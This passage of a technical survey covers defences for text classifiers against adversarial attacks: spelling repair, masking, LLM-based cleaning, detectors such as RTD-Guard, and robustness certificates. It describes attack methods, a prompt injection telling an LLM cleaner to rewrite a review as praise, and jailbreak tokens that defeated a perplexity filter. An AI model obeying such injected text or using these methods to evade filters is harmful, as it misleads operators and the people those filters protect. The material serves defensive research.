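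Jones and colleagues named the two properties that a good code needs. It is stable if alterations of a text lead to few different codes, and faithful if the codes keep enough information for the task. These goals conflict. "Bland" and "blend" differ by one letter, so a typing error can turn one into the other, and a perfectly stable code must give both words the same code. For the same reason, it must merge "blend" with "bleed", and "bleed" with "breed". A "bland film" and a "new breed of film" then share a code, although readers would not confuse them. Merging "now" with "not" would be worse, because the classifier could no longer distinguish "now worth seeing" from "not worth seeing".

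Smaller groups avoid these losses but give the attacker more codes to choose from. The best group size depends on the task. A spam filter may work well even if it can't distinguish "bland" from "blend", but a fact-checker has to distinguish dates that differ by a single digit.

### Spelling repair in a phishing filter

*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, October 2025) compares two ways of preparing emails. Basic cleaning puts everything in lower case, removes numbers, special characters and very common words, and replaces each link with a standard word. The fuller version adds ordinary spelling software, which corrects spelling with at most two character edits per word and splits words that have run together, such as "travelagency".

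They attacked 498 phishing emails with the misspelling attack DeepWordBug, then cleaned the emails that had fooled each classifier. The table gives the share of those emails that each classifier labelled correctly after cleaning. Each classifier used averaged word vectors and was tested on emails altered specifically to fool it.

| Classifier | Basic cleaning | With spelling repair and word splitting |
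|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 15.8% | 94.2% |
| Small neural network | 18.2% | 88.8% |
| Random forest | 15.5% | 87.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 16.9% | 46.7% |
| Support vector machine | 85.1% | 77.5% |

These percentages leave out the emails on which the attack failed. For logistic regression, the attack failed on 12 of the 498 emails, and the fuller cleaning restored the correct classification of another 406. Robust accuracy is therefore about 84%, provided that cleaning did not cause any of the 12 to be misclassified. With basic cleaning, it is about 16%.

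A version of TextBugger that also used only character edits was harder to undo. Logistic regression correctly classified 56% of the emails that had fooled it after the fuller cleaning, compared with 36% after basic cleaning. TextBugger had altered more than half of the words on average, which gives a spelling corrector many more chances to pick the wrong word.

Repair also worsened some results on unaltered email. Kulal and colleagues tested fifteen combinations of classifier and word representation on later emails. They measured F1, which combines the share of phishing caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The fuller cleaning raised F1 for nine combinations and lowered it for six, although they conclude that it consistently improved performance. The best combination's F1 fell from 86.6% to 84.4%. That classifier caught 93% of phishing instead of 90%, but by the study's figures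 it also flagged about 5.5% of legitimate emails instead of 3.6%. A company that receives 900 legitimate emails a day would have about 17 more false alarms daily.

One possible reason is that spelling mistakes can help identify phishing emails, which used to be full of them. A spelling corrector removes these mistakes along with those an attacker adds deliberately.

### Hiding words and filling the gaps

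A spelling corrector won't undo an attack that replaces "dull" with "flat", since both words are spelled correctly. Mask-and-refill, which Li, Song and Qiu described in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2023), can sometimes undo such a swap without knowing which word was changed.

1. Make several copies of the text and hide a random selection of words in each.
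2. Have a masked language model fill the gaps with words that fit the context.
3. Classify every copy and combine the results.

The method relies on adversarial examples being fragile. The label of the 20-word review changed only after the third synonym swap, so undoing one swap might be enough to restore it. If the cleaner hides each word with a probability of 30%, the chance that a copy hides at least one of the three swapped words is

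$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%.$$

The masked model may choose a poor replacement for a hidden word, such as "clever" in "the plot is ___". Each word that states the reviewer's opinion also has a 30% chance of being hidden in any copy, even if nobody has attacked the review. Hiding more words removes more of the attack but also more of the opinion. The method is also slow, because the application must run both the masked model and the classifier on every copy.

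### Removing noise inside the model

DiffuseDef, from 2024, leaves the words alone and cleans the vectors that an encoder such as BERT computes from them. It borrows from diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step. During training, the system adds random noise to the vector $h$ of an unaltered text:

$$h' = \sqrt{a}\,h + \sqrt{1-a}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains. A small network learns to predict the noise so that the system can subtract it. When a new text arrives, the system adds noise to its vector, removes it over several steps, repeats this with different noise and averages the results before classifying. If the attacker's edit moved the vector slightly away from those of normal texts, the denoising should move it back.

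The encoder processes the text only once, so the repetitions take less compute than in mask-and-refill. But the operator needs access to the model's internal vectors, which rules the method out for the festival's hosted LLM. A paraphrase's vector may also already look normal, in which case there is no noise to remove. The approach is still rare for text. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found only three diffusion-based defences for text classifiers.

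### Asking an LLM to repair the text

An LLM can clean text for another LLM without training. *Large Language Model Sentinel* (Lin, Tanaka and Zhao, 2024) introduced LLAMOS, a prompt that describes the classification task and states that the text may contain an attack. It instructs the cleaning LLM to leave natural text unchanged and to alter attacked text so that the classifier labels it correctly. It also suggests edits such as correcting clear spelling errors and removing redundant symbols.

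*ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that reasons before it answers, to check the input's characters, words, sentence structure and meaning in turn. The model then returns a repaired text with an explanation.

Both studies used PromptAttack and its nine kinds of edit. The table shows attack success rates before and after cleaning. In the last column, the attack's prompt also contained worked examples.

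| Cleaner and target | Texts | Standard attack | Attack with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLAMOS, GPT-3.5 | Six tasks, average | 42.3% → 13.2% | 48.8% → 19.4% |
| LLAMOS, GPT-3.5 | Short film reviews | 56.0% → 23.8% | 75.2% → 48.9% |
| LLAMOS, Llama-2-7b | Short film reviews | 66.8% → 21.2% | 48.4% → 37.8% |
| ExplainableGuard, GPT-3.5 | Three tasks, average | 37.3% → 24.2% | 42.9% → 24.3% |
| ExplainableGuard, GPT-3.5 | Short film reviews | 56.0% → 40.9% | 75.2% → 48.6% |
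| ExplainableGuard, GPT-3.5 | Long film reviews | 38.7% → 30.1% | – |

Both cleaners helped in every test, but GPT-3.5 still misclassified about half of the film reviews in the stronger attack. Both target models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how much a current LLM would gain from cleaning. The two studies report identical rates without a cleaner on short film reviews. Guan and colleagues probably reused the earlier figures, in which case their "before" and "after" rates may come from different attacked texts.

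LLAMOS did better when its prompt described the attack. One of the nine attacks adds one or two stray characters to the end of a sentence, such as a sad face after "a fast, funny, highly enjoyable movie". LLAMOS left the sad face in, and the target model labelled the review negative. After Lin and colleagues described such additions in the prompt, accuracy against the stronger form of this attack rose from 66.4% to 92.2%. An operator can add such a description in minutes, but only after discovering the attack.

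### A cleaner that decides what the writer meant

Instructing LLAMOS to make the classifier answer correctly is a problem because LLAMOS isn't given the correct label. It has to predict the label itself and edit the text to match. On one collection of sentence pairs, GPT-3.5 was right on 67.4% of texts that had been attacked and then cleaned, compared with 66.4% of the originals. The difference is too small to mean much, but removing the attack perfectly would only restore accuracy to 66.4%. Part of the benefit may come from LLAMOS solving the classification task itself.

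In an example from ExplainableGuard, a long review described a moving film with a disappointing end and closed with "I hate the movie". The cleaner flagged "hate" as an attack and changed it to "love". The correction was right because PromptAttack had changed the word. But a reader of the attacked review would have believed that the reviewer hated the film, so if a real visitor had written it, the cleaner would have reversed the visitor's verdict.

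LLAMOS, by contrast, kept the "not" when PromptAttack changed "a charming and often affecting journey" to "not a charming and often affecting journey". The target model then correctly labelled the sentence negative, but the evaluation counted this as a failure because the original was positive. Scoring cleaners against the original label can therefore penalise a cleaner for preserving the altered text's meaning and reward one for changing it. Evaluators should relabel the altered texts first, as in any test of an attack.

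Neither study reports accuracy on unaltered texts that have been through the cleaner, so it is unknown how often these cleaners damage unaltered reviews. Guan and colleagues compared cleaned texts with the originals by counting shared words and word pairs, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Short texts scored 0.81 to 0.89 and long reviews 0.62. However, the comparison included only successful repairs, and the measure can miss a change in meaning, since a review in which one "hate" becomes "love" would score close to 1.

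They also asked two people to judge the explanations for 40 successful repairs. At least one rater would have trusted the system on similar texts in 72.5% of cases, compared with 42.5% when the cleaner gave explanations without step-by-step reasoning. The raters never saw a failed repair with a persuasive explanation, where trust would do the most harm.

### What each method can undo

Full rewrites are the hardest alterations to undo because, when fluent, they contain no odd characters, misspellings or misplaced words. When GPT-4o paraphrased successful rewrites, it rarely restored the original label except in spam detection, although simplifying claims for fact-checkers roughly halved the attack's success. Layout attacks also survive most cleaning because the disguised phrase uses correctly spelled words in an unusual arrangement.

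| Method | Can undo | Cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| NFKC | Full-width and decorative letters | Homoglyphs from other alphabets, invisible characters, misspellings |
| Homoglyph table and removal of invisible characters | Listed homoglyphs, zero-width spaces | Unlisted homoglyphs, misspellings, synonyms |
| Spelling repair and word splitting | Most light misspellings, joined words | Heavy misspelling, a wrong but real word, synonyms |
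| One code for similar words | Typing errors that the groups cover | Synonyms, added or rearranged words |
| Mask-and-refill, denoising | Some misspellings and synonym swaps | Fluent rewrites |
| LLM repair | Misspellings, stray symbols, some swapped words | Fluent rewrites, changes that look like the writer's own choice |

### Did the attacker know about the cleaner?

Let $c$ be the cleaner and $f$ the classifier. In a static test, the evaluator finds a text $x'$ that fools the classifier alone, so that $f(x') \neq y$, and then checks whether $f(c(x'))$ is correct. In an adaptive test, the evaluator searches directly for a text that fools the two together:

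$$f(c(x')) \neq y.$$

An adaptive attacker keeps only the alterations that the cleaner would not undo. If cleaning corrects the classification of 94% of static adversarial examples, the attacker can study the other 6% to learn which alterations still work.

None of the five recent tests was adaptive in this sense. RAID's alterations and the homoglyphs in the fraudulent emails follow fixed recipes, so neither involved a search. Kulal and colleagues ran searches, but against classifiers that received the misspelled words uncorrected. PromptAttack likewise targeted GPT-3.5 and Llama without the cleaners in place. The evidence shows that cleaning works well against attackers who don't expect it.

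Lin and colleagues came closest by testing LLAMOS against a second LLM acting as the attacker. After the first cleaning, the target classified 96.1% of texts correctly. The attacker then edited the cleaned texts, and accuracy fell to 56.3%. The target classified these edited texts before LLAMOS had cleaned them again, so this figure does not measure the defended system. In a real pipeline, the cleaner always acts after the attacker. The accuracies after each later cleaning, between 83.6% and 91.4%, are more relevant. They may be too low because some edits changed the meaning of the text, such as one that turned "appreciate" into "depreciate", but they may also be too high because the attacker was not searching for edits that would survive the cleaner.

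The adversarially trained BERT classifier resisted nearly all the old TextFooler examples, but a new search still fooled it on most reviews. This suggests that a static test can greatly overstate a defense's robustness. No comparable test of these cleaners exists. The gap between static and new-search results could be smaller for a complete homoglyph table, which leaves the attacker no substitutions to find among the characters it covers.

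Attackers do not need to know how a cleaner works, or even that it exists, if they can test their texts on the live system. A visitor who submits reviews to the festival's website and watches the front page is testing the cleaner and the classifier together. Only attackers who prepare their texts elsewhere, on a surrogate model or in a private account, have to guess how the festival cleans its input.

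Random defences such as mask-and-refill need careful testing because the same text may receive a different score each time. An attack that chooses words by comparing scores can fail because of this noise, even when many adversarial examples exist. An evaluator should submit each candidate several times and average the scores, since a patient attacker could do the same.

### Damage to honest text

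Merging two spellings is safe only if the difference between them doesn't matter, which is often true only in English. Removing accents turns the German "schön" ("beautiful") into "schon" ("already"). Persian spelling uses an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, which a rule against hidden characters would delete. A homoglyph table can turn the Russian word "драма" ("drama") into a mixture of Cyrillic and Latin letters, which is the kind of text the table is meant to correct.

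The festival could apply its table only to words that mix alphabets, which would leave normal Russian words unchanged. The rule would miss an English word written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes. Mady and colleagues tested only English and regard the effect on other scripts as an open question.

Symbols and style can also carry meaning. In *Data interference*, Di Cristofaro (2025) describes how NFKC turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so "2⁵" becomes "25". Some emojis consist of two others joined by an invisible character, and deleting that character splits them. NFKC reduced the number of different characters in a test file from 8,160 to 5,850. Di Cristofaro also notes that look-alike letters are widespread on social media, where typefaces are part of a brand's identity. A filter that treats every such letter as an attack would misclassify a good deal of ordinary advertising.

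Spelling correctors cause the most trouble with words outside their dictionaries, such as slang, dialect and the names of directors and actors. Several cleaning rules also damage program code. Collapsing spaces can change what a Python program does, and a spelling corrector may change the name of a variable. An operator can limit the harm by giving the cleaned copy only to the classifier and keeping the original for publication, appeals and human review. Di Cristofaro similarly stores the original spelling beside the normalised one for language research.

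### An extra model to run and protect

Fixed rules take almost no time. An LLM cleaner needs a second call for every message, and that call is usually slower than the classification itself because the cleaner must write out the whole review, perhaps 270 tokens for 200 words, while the classifier returns a single word. A reasoning model also writes its analysis first. Guan and colleagues consider their system too slow for busy real-time applications, though neither they nor Lin and colleagues report a time. For comparison, the small DistilBERT classifier in Adjei and Ayivor's study needed 7.4 milliseconds per email on a graphics card. A delay of several seconds per review would be acceptable for the festival but not for a platform that screens live comments.

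Attackers can also target the cleaner. A spelling corrector may turn a carefully chosen misspelling into the wrong word, so that the defence produces the adversarial example. An LLM cleaner follows instructions and writes free text, which exposes it to prompt injection. A visitor could add a request to summarise the review as praise, and the classifier would then receive a normal favourable review with no trace of the request. The festival could reject any cleaned text that differs from the original in more than a few words. That limit would stop the cleaner from replacing a whole review, but it would still allow a change from "hate" to "love".

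## Detecting attacks and proving robustness

An operator can flag likely attacks and repair, reject or review only those texts. This works if enough of the flags are right to be worth acting on. The operator can also prove, without having to detect attacks, that no change within a stated set can alter the label a text receives.

### Finding words that do not fit

Word-substitution attacks often leave a word that doesn't fit the words around it. RTD-Guard, which Zhu and colleagues published in March 2026, finds such words with ELECTRA, a language model from 2020. During ELECTRA's training, one network replaced some tokens in ordinary text with plausible alternatives, and a second network learned to identify the replacements. RTD-Guard uses the second network without further training.

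1. ELECTRA gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. The classifier processes the text with and without the masks. Let $p$ be the probability of the label it first chose, and $p_m$ the probability of that same label after masking.
4. RTD-Guard flags the text if $(p - p_m)^2 > 0.09$, which means that the probability has changed by more than 0.3.

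An attack usually pushes a text just past the boundary between two labels, so masking a few of the replaced words tends to restore the original label. In an unaltered text, the five most unusual tokens are often names or rare words, which don't usually determine the label.

In one example, an attack changed "road cycling individual time trial" to "routing bicycles capita time experiments" in a news item about Olympic cycling. BERT then changed its label from sports to science and technology, with a probability of 63%. After masking, it assigned sports a probability of 98%, although the text still contained "routing" and "bicycles".

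Zhu and colleagues tested four word-substitution attacks on BERT classifiers. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that RTD-Guard caught when its threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of unaltered texts.

| Attack | News topics | Long film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 97.5% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| PWWS | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| BAE | 98.1% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
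| TextFooler with stricter limits | 100% | 96.3% | 100% |

A perplexity detector caught only 14–70% of attacks. An older method that deletes each word in turn caught 91–100%, but took 384 seconds to process 2,444 news items, while RTD-Guard took 35 seconds.

RTD-Guard is much better suited to detecting word substitution than fluent rewriting. When an LLM writes the whole sentence, every word fits its neighbours, so no word looks replaced to ELECTRA. The wrong label may also depend on words throughout the sentence, in which case masking five tokens would not reverse it. Zhu and colleagues did not test rewrites, arguing that such attacks rarely succeed and preserve meaning poorly, but they cite work from 2019 and 2021, before LLMs made good rewrites easy. Perplexity and LLM-based detectors missed nearly all the rewrites that Sultana and colleagues produced, and RTD-Guard has no published results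 on such texts.

The festival could use RTD-Guard only if its LLM service returns probabilities. A prompted LLM has no mask token, but deleting the suspicious words instead of masking them worked almost as well on news topics, catching 96–98% of attacks. Other languages would need their own version of ELECTRA.

The attackers in these tests did not know about the detector. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreaks with and without that knowledge. They put a perplexity filter in front of Llama-3-8B and added 20 specially chosen tokens to each of 50 harmful requests. Every attack failed when they chose the tokens by attacking the model alone, but nearly every attack succeeded when they attacked the model and the filter together. Their attacker had full access to both, which few real attackers would have.

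### When attacks are rare

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. It therefore flags 90 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages, and the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

A reviewer would have to read about 112 flagged messages to find one attack, or more than 1,000 at the 10% false alarm rate in RTD-Guard's results.

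For half of its flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag at most 0.009% of harmless messages, or about 1 in 11,000. Standard test sets are often too small to establish such a low rate. If a detector raised no false alarms on the 7,600 unaltered news items that Zhu and colleagues used, its true rate could still be as high as 0.04%, or 400 per million harmless messages.

The same detector would be far more useful where attacks are common. If 100 of the festival's 1,000 reviews were attacks, it would flag 90 of them and 9 harmless reviews, so 91% of its flags would be correct. Running a second detector on the platform's flagged messages can also help. If it had the same error rates and the two detectors' errors were independent, 81 attacks and about 100 harmless messages would remain flagged. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because harmless messages with unusual wording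 could trigger both detectors.

When most flags are wrong, an operator should choose a response that does little harm to honest users. Classifying a cleaned copy of a flagged message is safer for them than blocking it.

### Measures around the classifier

An application can delay or refuse a message that closely resembles several recent ones. The evidence for this measure is indirect, based on how many queries attacks need. Word-by-word searches often take hundreds of near-identical queries. A rewriting loop needs far fewer, and its versions can share few words, so a limit based on wording would miss them. Attackers can also use several accounts or rehearse in a private one.

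Hiding the classifier's scores makes it harder for an attacker to tell which edits help. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested a similar restriction in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*. Their classifier labels 100 copies of a text, each with different words masked, and combines the results. The attacker saw either the copies' average scores or only the share of copies that voted for each label. With vote shares, robust accuracy on news topics was higher against all three attacks tested.

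| Attack | Averaged scores | Vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 42.7% | 55.1% |
| BERT-Attack | 30.0% | 41.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 45.4% | 57.5% |

An edit changes the vote share only if it changes the label of at least one copy, so the attacker sees no effect from many useful edits. Zeng and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the way this hinders the attacker's search. A better search could remove some of that improvement, as LBA's success with labels alone suggests. Most applications can hide scores without any drawback, but doing so will probably only slow attackers down.

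Disagreement between two models can also be a sign of an attack. In the tests by Lan and colleagues, texts altered to fool Jev fooled other models much less often, so a second model would have given a different answer in many of the cases where Jev was wrong. But models also disagree about ordinary messages. If there are two possible labels, and two models each label 95% of messages correctly with independent errors, they disagree on 9.5% of messages. An attacker who can test texts on the live application can also search for wording that fools both models.

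Sending uncertain cases to a person works best against attacks that stop as soon as the label changes. Zhu and colleagues print three adversarial examples that BERT mislabelled with probabilities of 54%, 63% and 72%. It had labelled the originals correctly with probabilities of 97–99%. A review threshold of 80% would have caught all three adversarial examples, but they are only illustrations, and an attacker who sees the scores can keep editing until the classifier is confident. The confidence threshold that Hu and colleagues simulated for Jev also let many wrong decisions through.

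### Checking every substitution at once

A certificate of robustness is a proof that a model gives the same label to every text in a stated set. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) produced such proofs with interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest values that each number the model computes could take.

The small sentiment classifier described earlier adds word weights to a bias of +0.3 and calls a review positive if the total $z$ is above zero. Suppose an attacker may change "dull" to "unexciting" and "overlong" to "lengthy" in the review "Dull and overlong." The weight of the first word then lies between −1.2 and −0.2 and that of the last between −0.5 and +0.1, so

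$$-1.4 \le z \le 0.2.$$

The range extends above zero, so the classifier has no certificate for this review. If training lowered the weight of "unexciting" to −0.6, the highest possible total would be −0.2. A single calculation would then prove that no combination can make the review positive.

In a neural network, the calculation starts with a range for each number in each word's vector and computes the resulting ranges layer by layer. The ranges usually widen because the method allows combinations of values that no real text could produce, so a proof can fail even when no successful attack exists. Jia and colleagues trained their networks to keep the final range narrow.

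Each word could have up to eight substitutes, which gave a typical long film review about $10^{31}$ variants. The best network was certified robust on 74.2% of 1,000 reviews. A genetic attack reduced its accuracy to 75.0%, so the proofs covered nearly all the reviews on which it was robust. Certifying all the reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. The drawback was lower clean accuracy, 81% compared with 89% after ordinary training.

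The certified network's confidence in an unaltered review was also a better indicator of whether an attack could succeed. Of the reviews on which the attack succeeded, the certified network had originally been more than 70% confident about only 14%. The ordinary network had been that confident about 92%, so its confidence gave little warning.

Computing interval bounds requires access to the model's parameters, so the method can't be used on the festival's hosted LLM. Zeng and colleagues add that it is hard to apply even to a model the size of BERT.

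### Voting on masked copies

Random masking, a form of randomised smoothing, treats the classifier as a black box. The application makes many copies of a text, hides most of the words in each at random, has the classifier label every copy, and chooses the most common label. If the masks in a copy hide every word that the attacker changed, that copy is identical to one made from the original text and receives the same label.

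Suppose a review has 20 words, each copy keeps two of them, and an attacker changes two words. Of the 190 possible pairs of words to keep, 153 contain neither changed word, so the attack can affect at most 37 pairs, or 19.5% of the votes. If "unfavourable" received more than 69.5% of the votes on the original, it will still have more than half after any two-word change.

For a text of $h$ words, copies that keep $k$ words, and an attacker who changes $d$ words, the largest possible shift in the votes is

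$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}.$$

| Words changed | Largest shift in votes | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 19.5% | 69.5% |
| 3 | 28.4% | 78.4% |
| 4 | 36.8% | 86.8% |
| 5 | 44.7% | 94.7% |
| 6 | 52.1% | No certificate possible |

Keeping more words makes the votes more accurate but the proof weaker. If each copy kept ten of the 20 words, two changes could affect 76% of the votes, so even a unanimous vote would not prove that the result is robust to them.

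Zeng and colleagues use a less demanding condition. They multiply $\Delta$ by $\beta$, the probability that the classifier votes for the original label when at least one of the changed positions is visible. In their experiments, they approximate $\beta$ by the label's overall share of the votes, which lowers the requirement in the two-word example from 69.5% to 62.1%. They justify this approximation by averaging over randomly chosen positions, but an attacker would choose the positions that matter most, so the true $\beta$ could be higher. The calculation above sets $\beta$ to 1, which is safe for any choice of positions.

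The experiments used RoBERTa, trained on masked text, with 1,000 copies of each text to choose a label and another 5,000 to certify it. Doing the same for 1,000 festival reviews would take six million calls to the LLM service. The table shows how much clean accuracy falls and how many changed words the certificates cover for at least half of the texts.

| Words hidden | News topics, accuracy | News topics, changes covered | Short film reviews, accuracy | Short film reviews, changes covered |
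|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | None |

News items often contain many words that indicate the topic, so the few words that random masking leaves visible may be enough to classify them. A short film review may express its verdict in a single word, which is masked in most copies. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to search ranking, where the model compares texts instead of labelling them.

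### What a proof leaves out

Certificates for a few changed words don't cover rewriting. The rewritten festival review that began "By the time the credits rolled" shares few words with the original, so it has far more changes than any of these certificates cover.

Random masking also doesn't cover insertions, because an added word shifts all the later words. Random deletion does cover them. If each copy of a text loses 90% of its words at random, 90% of the copies lose an inserted word and are then just like copies of the original. *CERT-ED* (2024) uses a fixed deletion rate. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, which can usually spare more. On spam, reviews and unreliable news, this increased the average number of certified edits by more than 50% over earlier methods and reduced clean accuracy by at most 2%. Each text took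 1,000 model calls to label and 4,000 to certify.

Huang and colleagues also report that the certificates cover up to $10^{30}$ times as many texts as before. For a text of 200 tokens, with 50,000 possible replacements for each, that increase amounts to only about five extra edits, because a single substitution already produces ten million variants. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits is only a proxy for meaning.

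Interval bounds don't cover synonyms or misspellings missing from the list of substitutes. If the list wrongly includes a word, the classifier has to ignore a real difference. Long chains of near-synonyms can also connect words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its neighbours, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

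Random masking needs no list of allowed replacements, but it covers every replacement, including those that change the correct label. A one-word certificate for "The film was dull" would prove that the classifier also labels "The film was superb" as unfavourable. Large certificates therefore make sense only for texts that express the same verdict several times. A certificate also proves only that a label is stable, not that it is correct.

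Estimating the vote share from a sample of copies adds statistical error. If 730 of 1,000 copies vote "unfavourable", the true share is at least 70.6% with 95% confidence, which is enough to cover two changed words in the 20-word review. If 73 of 100 copies do, the lower limit is only about 65%, which is too low to certify two changes. Even with enough copies, the guarantee for each text has up to a 5% chance of being based on an overestimated share.

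### Certificates for large language models

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, certified the robustness of GPT-3.5 as a classifier through its ordinary interface. An LLM first shortens the text to its most important words. The method then makes 1,000 copies, replaces random words in them with synonyms, discards copies whose meaning seems to differ, and counts GPT-3.5's votes on the rest. The certificates covered an average of 1.58 changed words per short film review and 3.51 per news item.

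These figures are weaker than they look because they apply to the shortened text, and an attacker's edit could affect which words the LLM keeps. The proof also assumes that two texts become identical once the changed words are hidden, but a synonym chosen for a hidden word depends on what that word was. In separate tests on Vicuna, a 2023 open model, TextBugger succeeded on 41.3% of film reviews despite the defence.

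Chen and colleagues certified GPT-4o as a detector of harmful requests. They replaced each token with a random one 10% of the time and measured how often GPT-4o still flagged the request. Across 50 requests, with 1,000,000 noisy copies of each, the certificates covered an average of 2.02 token substitutions. Masking tokens instead of replacing them gave an average of 2.00.

These results depend on an extremely low threshold. The detector classifies a request as harmful if GPT-4o flags as few as 46 of a million copies. If an attacker changes two tokens, the masked version hides both in only 1% of copies. If GPT-4o flagged every copy of the original request, it would flag at least 10,000 of a million copies of the altered one. That minimum is far above 46 but far below half. When Chen and colleagues recalculated six configurations with thresholds of 10% and 50%, the average number of certified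 substitutions fell to zero.

A low threshold also makes false alarms more likely. A harmless request would count as harmful if GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1 in 20,000 of the request's noisy copies. Chen and colleagues used harmless prompts to choose the threshold but did not measure the false alarm rate on a separate set of harmless prompts.

Certificates for these short requests could not have been much larger. By the researchers' annotations, changing about three tokens would on average remove the harmful meaning, so certificates should cover no more than about two. Longer texts raise this limit more than they enlarge the certificates. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the certificates for Llama-3-8B covered fewer than seven. The certificates also exclude insertions and deletions, so they may not cover even one misspelling, which can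 turn one token into two.

Random defences looked better in attack tests. The attack that defeated the perplexity filter failed on 64–82% of requests when Llama-3-8B had a random defence. Chen and colleagues consider these figures too optimistic, because 20 added tokens should often be enough to make a detector accept a harmful request. They suggest that the randomness disrupted the attack's search without removing the weaknesses.

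*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) strengthens robustness certificates by correcting a systematic shift that random prompt changes cause in a model's internal outputs. The correction requires no retraining and recovers much of the lost performance. However, the certificates cover random changes that preserve meaning, not those chosen by an attacker.
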